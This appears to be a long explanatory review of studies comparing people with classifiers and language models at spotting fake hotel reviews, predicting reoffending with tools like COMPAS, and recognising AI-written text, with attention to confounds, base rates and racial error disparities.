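The best classifier was a support vector machine, which learns a weight for each feature of a text and adds up the weights. Its features were single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and counts from a program that sorts words into psychological categories. To cross-validate it, the researchers divided the 20 hotels into five groups of four, trained it on the 640 reviews of 16 hotels, tested it on the other 160, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group.

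The classifier's accuracy was 89.8%, with precision and recall also at 89.8% for both kinds of review. A version that used only single words reached 88.4%. One that used only counts of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, still reached 73.0%.

Ott and colleagues warn that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because the students saw only one of the five test groups. That can hardly explain the 28-point gap between the classifier and the best student. A more serious problem is that the classifier was trained on 640 labelled reviews, half of them fakes from the same pool of workers, while the students had seen none and got no feedback. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the students would have done after working through a few hundred labelled examples. Later studies have looked at how experience affects people's judgments of AI-written text.

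Language models allow a comparison in which the machine, too, gets no labelled examples. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on an extended version of the hotel data, which has 1,600 reviews, including negative ones. Given only a description of the task, the models were right on 49% to 59% of reviews. The best, GPT-4o, scored 58.5%, about a percentage point above the average student in 2011. Its score rose to 68.4% when it was given no more than ten randomly chosen labelled examples. Llama 3.1, a much smaller model, went from 52.4% without examples to 92.3% after further training (fine-tuning) on labelled reviews from the collection.

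A machine given no labelled examples does about as well as the students did, and one given plenty does about as well as the 2011 classifier. The test sets are not identical, but this is good evidence that most of the original gap between the students and the classifier came from the labelled examples.

### Other cities, trades and websites

Such a head start is legitimate if what the classifier learned also holds for other fake reviews. In *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, Li, Ott and colleagues (2014) trained a classifier on the Chicago hotel reviews. It scored 79.9% on reviews of New York hotels and 78.5% on reviews of Chicago restaurants, but only 55.0% on reviews of doctors.

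These tests covered different subjects, but the fakes still came from Mechanical Turk workers. Li's team therefore also had fourteen hotel employees write flattering reviews of their own hotels and hostile ones of a competitor. A classifier could tell the employees' fakes from the crowd workers' 76% of the time. The 2011 study had found that a lack of spatial details, such as the location or the bathroom, was a sign of a crowd worker's fake, but employees praising their own hotels included plenty of these details.

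The method was much less accurate on Yelp reviews. Yelp's software filters out suspicious reviews but leaves them visible, and Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, treated the filtered ones as fake. They closely matched the 2011 set-up, using positive reviews of popular Chicago hotels and equal numbers of each kind. The same approach classified 67.6% of the hotel reviews correctly, and 68.5% of restaurant reviews. Their version scored 88.8% on Ott's own data, so errors in reproducing the method don't explain the lower accuracy on Yelp.

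When the classifier was trained on Ott's 800 reviews instead of Yelp reviews, its accuracy on Yelp reviews of the same 20 hotels fell to 53%. It flagged about 31% of the filtered reviews, close to the share of paid fakes the students had caught.

Yelp's labels may be unreliable, because nobody outside the company knows how the filter works or how often it is wrong. Bad labels would lower any classifier's score. Mukherjee's team defends the labels by citing the behaviour of the filtered reviewers. Three quarters of them had posted six or more reviews in a single day, while 90% of the other reviewers had never posted more than three in a day. But the team also suspects that Yelp filters on this sort of behaviour, in which case the pattern would appear whether or not the reviews were fake. The Yelp result is therefore strong evidence that the 2011 classifier can't reproduce Yelp's filtering,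 but weaker evidence about how well it detects lies.

### Learning how a data set was made

In the Chicago data, the fake and truthful reviews differ in more than honesty. The fakes came from people paid to write them, who spent a few minutes on each and worked from the hotel's website. The truthful ones came from people who had reviewed on TripAdvisor before and had presumably stayed at the hotel. A classifier can use any difference in how the two groups write, even one unrelated to lying.

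The words with the largest weights fit this account. "Chicago", "luxury", "vacation" and "my husband" counted as evidence that a review was deceptive, while "bathroom", "floor", "small" and the dollar sign counted as evidence that it was truthful. Some of these differences probably arise because the writer had never seen the room, which is true of many fake reviews. Others may only reflect how crowd workers fill a text box.

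In *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022) separated these influences using smartphone reviews. Some paid participants reviewed a phone they owned, either honestly or by giving the opposite of their real opinion. Others invented reviews of phones they had never owned. The team also collected Amazon reviews by verified buyers, matching them by phone and star rating as closely as possible. They then trained classifiers on different combinations of these reviews.

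| What differed between the fake and truthful reviews | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60–70% |
| Honesty and whether the writer owned the phone | 66–74% |
| Honesty and where the review came from | 84–87% |
| All three | 88% |

In the last row, as in the hotel study, people who didn't know the product were paid to write the fakes, and the truthful reviews came from a website. Accuracy was almost the same in both. When the reviews differed only in honesty, accuracy was about 20 to 30 points lower. Most of the inflation came from the source of the reviews, and a smaller part came from the writers not knowing the product.

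The students could not use this shortcut because nobody had told them that "deceptive" meant "written by a crowd worker with the hotel's website open", and they saw no examples from which they might have guessed it.

Miah and colleagues also ran their language models on Soldner's phone reviews, using only those, honest and dishonest, written by paid participants who owned the phone.

| | Hotel reviews | Phone reviews, one source |
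|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o, best result with up to ten examples | 74.5% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1, no examples | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 92.3% | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2, no examples | 49.3% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 90.3% | 73.6% |

Without examples, the models scored lower on the hotel reviews than on the phone reviews. Fine-tuning added about 40 points on the hotel reviews and 14 to 16 on the phone reviews. The two collections also differ in subject and size, so the source of the reviews may not fully explain these differences. Another sign that the paid hotel fakes resemble one another is that, of the ten reviews most similar to a given fake, about seven were also fakes, compared with the five expected in a balanced set.

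### People and language models since 2025

In the most recent studies, people and language models given no labelled examples both perform close to chance. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 288 British adults 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model. Detecting these machine-written fakes is a different task from spotting a human liar. The researchers told o1 to include typos and vary the length so that its reviews would pass as human.

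People judged the hotel reviews correctly 50.8% of the time. They recognised 66% of the real reviews and 36% of the fakes, so they again showed truth bias. Seven language models, including o1, scored between 36% and 50%. They had an even stronger truth bias, catching about 9% of the fakes on average, and Grok-3 labelled every review real. With only 50 reviews, one answer changes a model's score by two points, so the models that scored 48% or 50% did about as well as people.

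Pooling the 288 people's judgments would probably not have helped much, because they shared a bad rule of thumb. They distrusted glowing reviews, which helped them catch enthusiastic fakes but led them to reject real five-star reviews and accept lukewarm fakes. The models instead tended to label long reviews as real. The fakes in this sample averaged 66 words and the real reviews 36. That difference could be chance in so small a set, but it would still have reduced the models' accuracy, so an accident in how a data set was made can lower a machine's score as well as raise it.

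*Represented but misread* (2026) tested a group of open models on the Chicago hotel reviews. Their d′ ranged from 0.00 to 0.86, almost the same range as the three students' 0.17 to 0.80. After the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the models answered "Truthful" 83% to 92% of the time. The strongest commercial models of late 2026 may do better, but neither this study nor the two from 2025 tested them.

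The study also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. These separated the two kinds of review with a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0, equivalent to an accuracy of roughly 89% to 93% for a judge who favors neither answer. The models' internal activity therefore differed between the two kinds of review in a way that barely affected their answers. A classifier that only counted words reached a d′ of 2.44 on the same reviews, so the difference need not be one of honesty, and the paper describes the cues as specific to this collection.

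## Predicting reoffending

Untrained people predicted reoffending about as accurately as software that American courts use, whereas the students who read hotel reviews did much worse than a classifier. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared the public's predictions of which criminal defendants would reoffend with those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk to help courts decide on bail, sentencing and parole. A majority vote of 20 people was correct for 67.0% of defendants, and COMPAS was correct for 65.2%.

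### Fifty defendants each

The records covered 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and included their COMPAS scores and whether police arrested them again within two years. Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 of these defendants at random and recruited 400 workers on Mechanical Turk.

Each worker read 50 short descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. A description gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record, including any juvenile record. After every answer, workers learned whether they had been right and saw their accuracy so far. They earned $1, plus a $5 bonus if they got more than 65% right. A second group did the same task with descriptions that also gave the defendant's race.

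This gave 20 answers per defendant in each group. Dressel and Farid combined them by majority vote.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average worker, race not shown | 62% |
| Majority of 20, race not shown | 67.0% |
| Majority of 20, race shown | 66.5% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% |

Individual workers scored between 38% and 80%. Much of that spread is probably luck, because 400 equally skilled people answering 50 questions each would also score between roughly 40% and 80%.

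Voting raised accuracy by only about five percentage points. If 20 people were each correct 62% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be correct about 86% of the time. The workers evidently misjudged many of the same defendants.

COMPAS tied with the workers' combined vote, but it beat the individual workers by a small but statistically significant margin, as Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. Several of these researchers had spent their careers on risk assessment, and their article appeared in a journal for probation professionals.

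*Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) repeated the version of the experiment without race, using the same defendants and procedure, and found no significant difference from the workers' original results in accuracy or in either kind of error.

### Three readings of a tie

Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS's predictions are no more accurate or fair than those of people with little or no criminal justice expertise. They added that their results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction".

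The results are little evidence that people are good at this task. Police rearrested 48% of the 1,000 defendants, so someone who always predicted that a defendant would not reoffend would be right 52% of the time. The average worker did ten points better, which shows some skill, but was still wrong about more than a third of defendants.

Or perhaps nobody can do much better with this information, as Dressel and Farid's other main result suggests. They fitted a simple linear model to just two facts, age and number of prior convictions, and its accuracy was close to that of COMPAS. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, a model with seven facts scored 66.6%, the two-fact model scored almost the same, and COMPAS scored 65.4%. (These figures differ slightly from those for the 1,000 defendants above.) *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed an experiment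 with offenders sentenced in another state, Pennsylvania, where the algorithm's accuracy was similar, at 67% of the 1,983 cases examined.

Dressel and Farid stress that COMPAS has 137 features, which makes its failure to beat a two-feature model look bad. Holsinger and colleagues reply that COMPAS collects a lot of information for other purposes, such as planning supervision, and that relatively little of the information that can change over time counts towards the overall risk score.

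If age and record contain most of the usable information, any sensible method will reach about 67% accuracy, and a tie with people is little evidence of how well COMPAS was built. But this limit may apply only to predictions from these few facts. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found that a statistical model ranked offenders by risk more accurately when it had ten more facts about each one.

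Dressel has another objection to these tools, which doesn't depend on how well the untrained workers did. She told Scientific American, in *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, that 65% to 70% accuracy is too low for decisions that can keep someone in jail for weeks before trial.

### Errors by race

COMPAS was already controversial because a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica had concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. The workers' errors also disadvantaged Black defendants, even though the first group never saw the defendants' race.

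*Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) broke down the results by race and outcome. The error rates below follow from its accuracy figures.

| Error | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd predicted reoffending, no rearrest | 45% | 25% |
| COMPAS predicted reoffending, no rearrest | 39% | 31% |
| Crowd predicted no reoffending, rearrest | 26% | 50% |
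| COMPAS predicted no reoffending, rearrest | 26% | 40% |

Tan and colleagues calculated their accuracy figures on held-out parts of the data, so small differences between the crowd and COMPAS mean little. Both predictors wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than white defendants, and wrongly cleared white defendants more often. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, because it was 66% to 68% for both races and both predictors.

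A description that omits race can still carry information about it. Black defendants in American data tend to be younger, for example, and both the workers and COMPAS treated youth as a sign of risk. The disparity also has an arithmetical cause. If "high risk" means the same chance of rearrest for both groups, but police rearrest one group more often, an imperfect predictor must have different error rates for the two groups. The shared pattern therefore does not prove that the workers and the software shared a prejudice, but replacing COMPAS with these workers would not have removed the disparity.

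Telling workers the defendant's race changed their judgements slightly. Tan's team found that white defendants' scores on a ten-point risk scale fell by about 0.16 and other defendants' rose by about 0.14. Different workers rated the defendants with and without this information, so even this small shift is uncertain.

### Yes or no, or how likely

Courts generally see a risk score from these tools and can weigh it with other considerations. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, therefore asked whether the crowd's answers could also serve as probabilities. He used the share of workers who predicted the defendant would reoffend, so 15 out of 20 became a predicted risk of 75%.

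Bansak's main test was calibration. If a method is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk will reoffend. Bansak sorted predictions into ten bands and compared the average prediction in each band with the share of defendants who reoffended. He did this for the crowd and for two statistical models trained on the same kind of facts. One was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the facts into a probability. The other used boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before.

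Both models were better calibrated than the crowd. In five or six of the ten bands, depending on how Bansak estimated uncertainty, the crowd's result fell outside the 95% range for the boosted trees. The crowd was overconfident, with many predictions close to 0% or 100%.

The difference between them was less clear on the usual measures. Besides accuracy, Bansak reported the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The crowd's AUC was 0.709. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, so the crowd ranked defendants about as well as such tools usually do.

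The crowd's accuracy and AUC were inside the models' 95% ranges when Bansak treated the 1,000 defendants as one of many possible samples. They were outside those ranges when he kept the defendants fixed and varied the training data. He calls this limited and perhaps inconclusive evidence that the models were better.

He prefers the Brier score, which is the average of (predicted probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for reoffending and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the person does not reoffend, a prediction of 60% scores 0.36 and one of 95% scores 0.90, but both count equally as errors when measuring accuracy. Forecasters get their best expected Brier score only by giving the probability they believe, which is not true of accuracy or AUC.

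Bansak's criticism matters to anyone who would use the crowd's vote as a risk score. It is less convincing as evidence about how people judge risk, because the workers never gave probabilities. If all 20 thought a defendant had a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 would say yes, and the crowd's score would be 100%. A correction can often fix this overconfidence if the ranking is sound. Bansak doubts that it would here, because defendants in a higher band did not always reoffend more often than those in the band below, though he notes that this may be due to chance.

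### Changing the test

Lin and colleagues let people answer on a 30-point probability scale, which removes that problem. They recruited 645 workers, who gave 32,250 answers, and told them how common reoffending was in the group they were judging. Each worker's bonus depended on their Brier score.

Lin's team first repeated the original test with the same 1,000 defendants. It then changed the outcome from any arrest to an arrest for a violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants had. The team randomly assigned workers to get feedback after every answer or no feedback at all. For workers with feedback, it scored only the last ten answers, when they had learned the most.

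| | Any arrest (48%) | Violent arrest (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, no feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People, with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lin's logistic regression | 68% | 89% |
| Always answering no | 52% | 89% |

In the original conditions, people and COMPAS were again about equally accurate. For violent arrests, people without feedback were 29 percentage points less accurate than COMPAS, and people with feedback were six points less accurate. But COMPAS's 89% accuracy was no higher than that of a rule that predicts no violent arrests, so it does not by itself show that COMPAS can predict violence.

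Lin's team also used two sets of offenders from other states, scored with a different tool, the LSI-R. The base rates were 29% and 9%. People were again less accurate than the tool and the team's own model, especially without feedback. These sets also differ in place and population, and one counts a return to prison instead of an arrest, so the base rate may not be the only reason for the gap.

The LSI-R records made it possible to test how much information people can use. Some workers saw only age, sex and number of past arrests, while others saw age and sex with a sentence on each of ten risk factors, such as employment and drug use. The longer descriptions made almost no difference to the accuracy of the workers or the statistical model. So few people reoffended that "no" was nearly always the best yes-or-no answer, regardless of how much was known about the person.

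Ranking measures showed a difference that accuracy missed. With the longer descriptions, the model's AUC improved and people's barely changed. Lin's team also asked what share of all reoffenders would be in the half of the group rated riskiest. A random ordering would put 50% of them there. These are the results for the longer descriptions, without feedback:

| Base rate | People | LSI-R | Lin's logistic regression |
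|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 57% | 62% | 66% |
| 9% | 58% | 74% | 80% |

With the short descriptions, people ranked offenders about as well as the model did. The extra facts did not confuse people, but people failed to use them.

These AUCs are not comparable with Bansak's 0.709 for the crowd. Lin's team averaged the AUCs of individual workers, whereas Bansak ranked defendants by the votes of 20 people, and a crowd usually ranks better than its average member.

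### Why feedback and an even split help people

When about half the defendants reoffend, how readily someone predicts reoffending has little effect on their accuracy, because there are about as many chances to raise a false alarm as to miss a reoffender. When only 11% reoffend, there are eight times as many chances for a false alarm as for a miss, so accuracy depends mostly on predicting reoffending rarely.

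People tend not to adjust enough for base rates, which psychologists call base rate neglect. Lin's workers overestimated the risk in all three groups with lower base rates, even though the instructions repeatedly gave the correct rate.

Feedback corrects it without any need to reason about probabilities. Someone who keeps saying yes keeps seeing that they were wrong, and starts saying it less. An invented worker shows how much this can change the score:

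| | Says yes to reoffenders | Says yes to others | Accuracy at 48% | Accuracy at 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| After feedback | 20% | 9% | 57% | 83% |

This worker is no better at telling the two groups apart after feedback, with a d′ (the measure used for the hotel reviews) of about 0.5 in both rows. The worker only says yes less often, which raises accuracy at the 11% base rate from 60% to 83%, the same gain that Lin's workers made. At a 48% base rate, the same change would slightly lower accuracy.

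The real workers may also have learned which facts matter. Lin's team found that they became less likely to predict reoffending as they went on. The team did not calculate AUC for them because their use of the probability scale changed over time, so the study can't show whether they got better at ranking people by risk.

Critics have emphasized the feedback. Holsinger and colleagues say that it gave laypeople the equivalent of years of experience, and that the short descriptions also helped by leaving out everything irrelevant. They also suspect that a task advertised as "Predicting Crime" attracted people with some background in the subject, and that the bonus led some to look up the best predictors. Nobody has tested either suspicion. Dressel and Farid answer that feedback does not make the comparison unrealistic, because real judges and probation officers have years of experience that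 the workers lacked. However, judges may never learn what became of the people they released, and people learn less from experience when they don't see the results of their decisions.

In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the laypeople's accuracy "likely an artefact of study design" because participants received feedback. Lin's results don't support that for the original defendants, where workers without feedback were only two percentage points less accurate. The even base rate and the small number of useful facts better explain the tie with the algorithm. Feedback matters much more for rare outcomes such as violent crime.

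### Whether people and COMPAS fail on the same defendants

Two predictors with the same accuracy could be wrong about entirely different people. The crowd and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of defendants, according to Dartmouth's account of the study, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). They would have agreed on about 55% if their mistakes had been unrelated.

Tan and colleagues split the defendants by who was right.

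| | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.0% |
| Only COMPAS right | 16.2% |
| Only the crowd right | 15.9% |
| Both wrong | 18.9% |

These shares put the crowd's accuracy at 64.9%, two points below Dressel and Farid's figure. Tan's team counted a ten–ten tie as a yes, which may explain the difference. If so, the rule for ties changed the human baseline by about as much as the crowd's accuracy differs from that of COMPAS.

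Someone who always knew whether to trust the crowd or COMPAS would correctly predict the outcome for 81% of defendants. Models trained to make that choice, or to combine both scores with the facts about the defendant, gained very little. On the 32% of defendants where the crowd and COMPAS disagreed, the best combined model had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.59 for a model without the COMPAS score.

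The likely reason is that both relied on the same two facts, first the number of prior offences and then age. The defendants both judged correctly were the easy cases. Those correctly judged high risk had 7.9 prior offences on average, while those correctly judged low risk had 0.34 and were about ten years older. The defendants both misjudged had no distinguishing features in the records, which fits the idea that the available facts limit everyone's accuracy.

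A newer analysis of the same answers also suggests that people judge the risk of reoffending much as a simple formula does. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied six datasets of human and machine judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. In five of them, people agreed with one another more than with the machine. In the sixth, on reoffending, workers agreed slightly more with a logistic regression than with one another, as measured by kappa.

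Berger's team then tried a procedure in which one person and the model answer separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. On the Broward defendants, this procedure was 2.3 points more accurate than a vote of three people and needed 44% fewer human judgements, but it was still less accurate than the model alone.

### Arrests and offences

Dressel and Farid asked workers whether a defendant would commit another crime, but the records show only whether police arrested the defendant again. A correct prediction of a crime that police never discovered therefore counted as an error. Lin's team asked about arrests instead, so its question matched the label.

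Goel, one of Lin's co-authors, told Scientific American that arrests for minor crimes depend on where police patrol, and that policing is concentrated in minority neighbourhoods. Holsinger and colleagues quote Dressel and Farid's observation that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. A model trained on arrest records learns to predict arrests, and so does a worker who gets feedback based on them. Their accuracy on these labels could rise without either getting better at predicting crime.

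Arrest records also don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this as a major obstacle to comparing tools with judges, who may jail people for reasons that the data do not record. They report mixed results from studies that made the comparison. In one, a machine-learning model could in theory have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. In another, a widely used pretrial tool wrongly flagged more defendants than judges did. They also describe a randomised trial with 1,891 cases in which judges followed that tool's recommendations 70% of the time, with no significant change in either kind of error.

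## Recognising AI-written text

People asked to tell AI writing from human writing have scored anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%, depending mostly on who they were. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) found that crowd workers couldn't tell GPT-3's writing from a person's. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that the majority vote of five readers was wrong about only one of 300 articles, even though language models had improved greatly by then.

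### Crowd workers and GPT-3

Clark's team tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, released in 2019 and 2020 and long obsolete. The passages were stories, local news and recipes, each cut off shortly after 100 words. Each of the 780 Mechanical Turk workers read five passages, some written by people and some by one of the models, and rated each one on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The scores below count only whether a worker chose the correct half of the scale.

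| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| News | 57% | 51% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% |
| All passages | 58% | 50% |

The workers did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's text from human writing. They called about two thirds of the passages human, much as the students who read hotel reviews showed a truth bias. They were as confident as they had been with GPT-2, choosing "definitely" about half the time.

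The untrained annotators' explanations focused on spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 handled well, and different annotators cited the same feature as evidence for opposite answers. Many underestimated what a model could write, including one who judged a passage human "because it talked about love which robots know nothing about".

Another 1,170 workers each received one of three short trainings before doing the GPT-3 task. The first was written advice to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar. The second was three practice passages, each followed by the answer and an explanation. The third was three practice pairs, each showing a human text and a machine text side by side.

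| Training | Accuracy | Machine texts called machine | Human texts called machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 36% |
| Written advice | 52% | 39% | 35% |
| Practice passages | 55% | 50% | 39% |
| Practice pairs | 53% | 50% | 44% |

(The last column follows from the published accuracy and recall, averaged over the three types of text.)

Only the practice passages produced a statistically significant rise in overall accuracy, and they made no significant difference for any single type of text. The practice pairs mainly made workers more likely to answer "machine", whether a person or a machine had written the passage. Confidence rose more than accuracy did. After the practice passages, workers chose "definitely" 65% of the time. Workers saw only three examples, so the experiment can't rule out that longer training would work.

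### Readers who work with AI text

Russell's team hired nine native English speakers through the freelancing website Upwork. All nine read the same 60 articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

Nine readers judged whether articles were AI-written, without any training or feedback. Four of them had hardly used language models, or had used them only for things other than writing. These four flagged 57% of GPT-4o's articles as AI-written, but also 52% of the human ones. The other five, who often used language models for writing and editing, flagged 93% of GPT-4o's articles and 3% of the human ones.

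These five then judged new batches of 60 articles by other models. The table shows accuracy, excluding two batches of deliberately disguised text.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers, average | 52% | – | – |
| Experienced readers, average | 95% | 92% | 88% |
| Experienced readers, lowest and highest | 90–98% | 75–100% | 58–100% |
| Majority of the five experienced readers | 100% | 100% | 98% |
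| Pangram (commercial) | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (open-source) | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| RADAR (open-source) | 83% | 50% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, simply asked | 95% | 92% | 77% |

Each article counts for 1.7 percentage points, so a score of 98% is hardly different from 100%. The "human" labels are also slightly less certain than the "AI" ones, because most of the articles appeared after ChatGPT's release and some of their authors may have used it.

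### Experience or selection?

Russell and colleagues credit the five readers' experience, but these readers had also passed a test that the other four never had to pass.

Of the first five people hired, only one did well, and that person edited AI-written text every day. To find more people like that, the researchers recruited ten freelancers who wrote or edited professionally and often used language models, and gave them five articles that most of the first group had misjudged. Five of the ten got fewer than the required four right. The other five went on to the full GPT-4o batch, where they needed to score 90%, and one more dropped out.

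The average of 95% on that batch is a poor estimate of what frequent users can do, because it leaves out anyone who scored below 90%. The later batches are a fairer test, since the articles were new. Russell's team was looking for the upper limit of human performance, and these batches show that some people can recognise AI-written text reliably. It is much less clear how well a typical frequent user would do, since six of the ten didn't qualify. The preliminary test was hard, though, and some who failed it might have managed ordinary articles.

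Experience probably explains much of the gap. Four of the ten experienced recruits reached 90% on articles where the inexperienced readers were close to guessing. The kind of experience may matter too. One of the inexperienced readers worked in finance and operations and used chatbots every day, but not for writing.

### What else changed between the studies

People without relevant experience scored about 50% in both studies. The results conflict only if "humans" refers to the same kind of people in each.

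Clark's workers got about 25 cents a passage, while Russell's readers got $2 an article plus bonuses and had to write a paragraph defending each answer. Russell's articles were also much longer, averaging more than 600 words. But the four inexperienced readers had the same articles and basic pay, and still scored 52%. So length and money don't make an untrained reader good at recognising AI-written text, though they may well help someone who knows what to look for.

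The effect of the change of model is harder to judge. GPT-3 was continuing from three human-written examples in its prompt, whereas the later chatbots wrote in their own style, with habits a regular user could learn. For example, 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included someone named Emily or Sarah. Few people in 2021 had read enough GPT-3 output to learn its habits, if it had any that obvious. The experienced readers of 2025 might have done badly on Clark's short passages, but neither study provides enough evidence to tell.

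*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) similarly criticises the whole literature because studies differ in genre, language, model and participants all at once, so their authors can only guess why the results differ.

### Why voting helped only the experienced readers

The five experienced readers averaged 88% accuracy on the o1-pro articles. If five readers with that accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 98.6% of the time. The actual majority vote was right on 59 of the 60 articles.

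The five annotators' mistakes were nearly unrelated because they looked for different things. One looked for stock names, another considered whether the quotations sounded natural, and another considered how specific the details were. The weakest annotator caught only 5 of the 30 o1-pro articles because they took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. The other four usually outvoted that annotator.

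A majority vote would not have made Clark's untrained workers more accurate. About 36% of them called a passage machine-written whether or not it was, and their chance-corrected agreement was close to zero, so a vote had no shared signal to pick up. A large panel of such workers would label nearly every passage human-written and be right half the time.

After the practice passages, workers were right about 55% of the time, flagging 50% of the machine texts and 39% of the human ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote of 25 workers would be right nearly 70% of the time. That figure is calculated rather than observed, and real readers would share some mistakes, but a short training that barely improves one person's score could matter much more when a study pools its annotators.

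### Better than which humans?

RADAR correctly classified 83% of the 60 articles in the GPT-4o batch, 31 points above the inexperienced readers but below every experienced one. The same result could therefore support a claim that RADAR beat humans or that it lost to them, depending on which readers were the baseline. The experts' advantage was partly due to selection, since readers had to score at least 90% on that batch to count as experts.

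GPTZero's result on the o1-pro articles doesn't have this problem, because the readers it was compared with had already qualified. GPTZero scored 88%, the same as the average of the five experienced readers. Four of the five did better than GPTZero, but the fifth scored 58% and pulled the average down. The readers' majority vote scored ten points higher than GPTZero. Whether GPTZero is "as good as an experienced human" therefore depends on whether it is compared with the readers' average, a typical reader or the majority vote.

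### Readers in 2026

Newer studies of ordinary readers mostly find what Clark's did. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants judged news texts by people and by six language models, and rated the two kinds almost identically. GPT-4o was one of the six. It was also among the models in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), where its texts scored 0.498 on a scale with 0.5 as the midpoint between human and machine. GPT-4o is more than two years old, so neither result is about current models.

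In another 2026 study, participants read one story by a person and one by ChatGPT and tried to pick the human author. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that they succeeded between 40% and 52% of the time, depending on the experiment. Participants familiar with fiction did no better than others, but those with experience of AI systems did. This supports Russell's explanation without relying on her selection test, although people who use AI a lot may differ in other ways that could explain the result.

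Some results are better than chance. Participants in *A moral Turing test* (2026) tried to identify who had written justifications for moral and other choices, and their accuracy was consistently above 50% but below 75%. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for AI-written answers to a survey. They did well, with an inter-rater agreement (alpha) of 0.718, against almost zero for Clark's workers. The paper suggests that the task may have been easy because respondents weren't trying to hide their use of AI.

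A low average can also hide a few very good readers. If one participant in ten were right 95% of the time and the others guessed, the group would average 54.5%, and most papers would report that people can barely do the task. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, found that most studies reported only accuracy pooled over all judgements. Pooled figures can't show whether any individual was unusually accurate.

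### Detectors in 2026

The best detectors now make very few mistakes on plain English text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found error rates near zero for Pangram. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT and 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from short prompts. Pangram made no errors, GPTZero missed two AI passages, and Originality.ai missed one but wrongly flagged 19 human passages, 16 of them fiction.

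General-purpose models have caught up with these specialised tools. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, described the task to current models, gave them no examples, and ran them on 36,427 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Carbon flagged one and Pangram none. (One of the authors works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.)

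Language models have only recently become able to recognise AI-written text. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o from 2024 scored 55% at identifying who had written the prose, GPT-5.2 from 2025 scored 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94%. These scores include human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, which are harder to classify. Fable recognised the AI's part in 81% of them.

Human readers cost more than machine classifiers, even when the two are similarly accurate. Checking 1,000 documents of about 750 words each costs $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram, according to figures from Desai and colleagues. Russell's team paid $2.82 per judgement including bonuses, so having five experienced readers vote on each of 1,000 articles would cost about $14,100.

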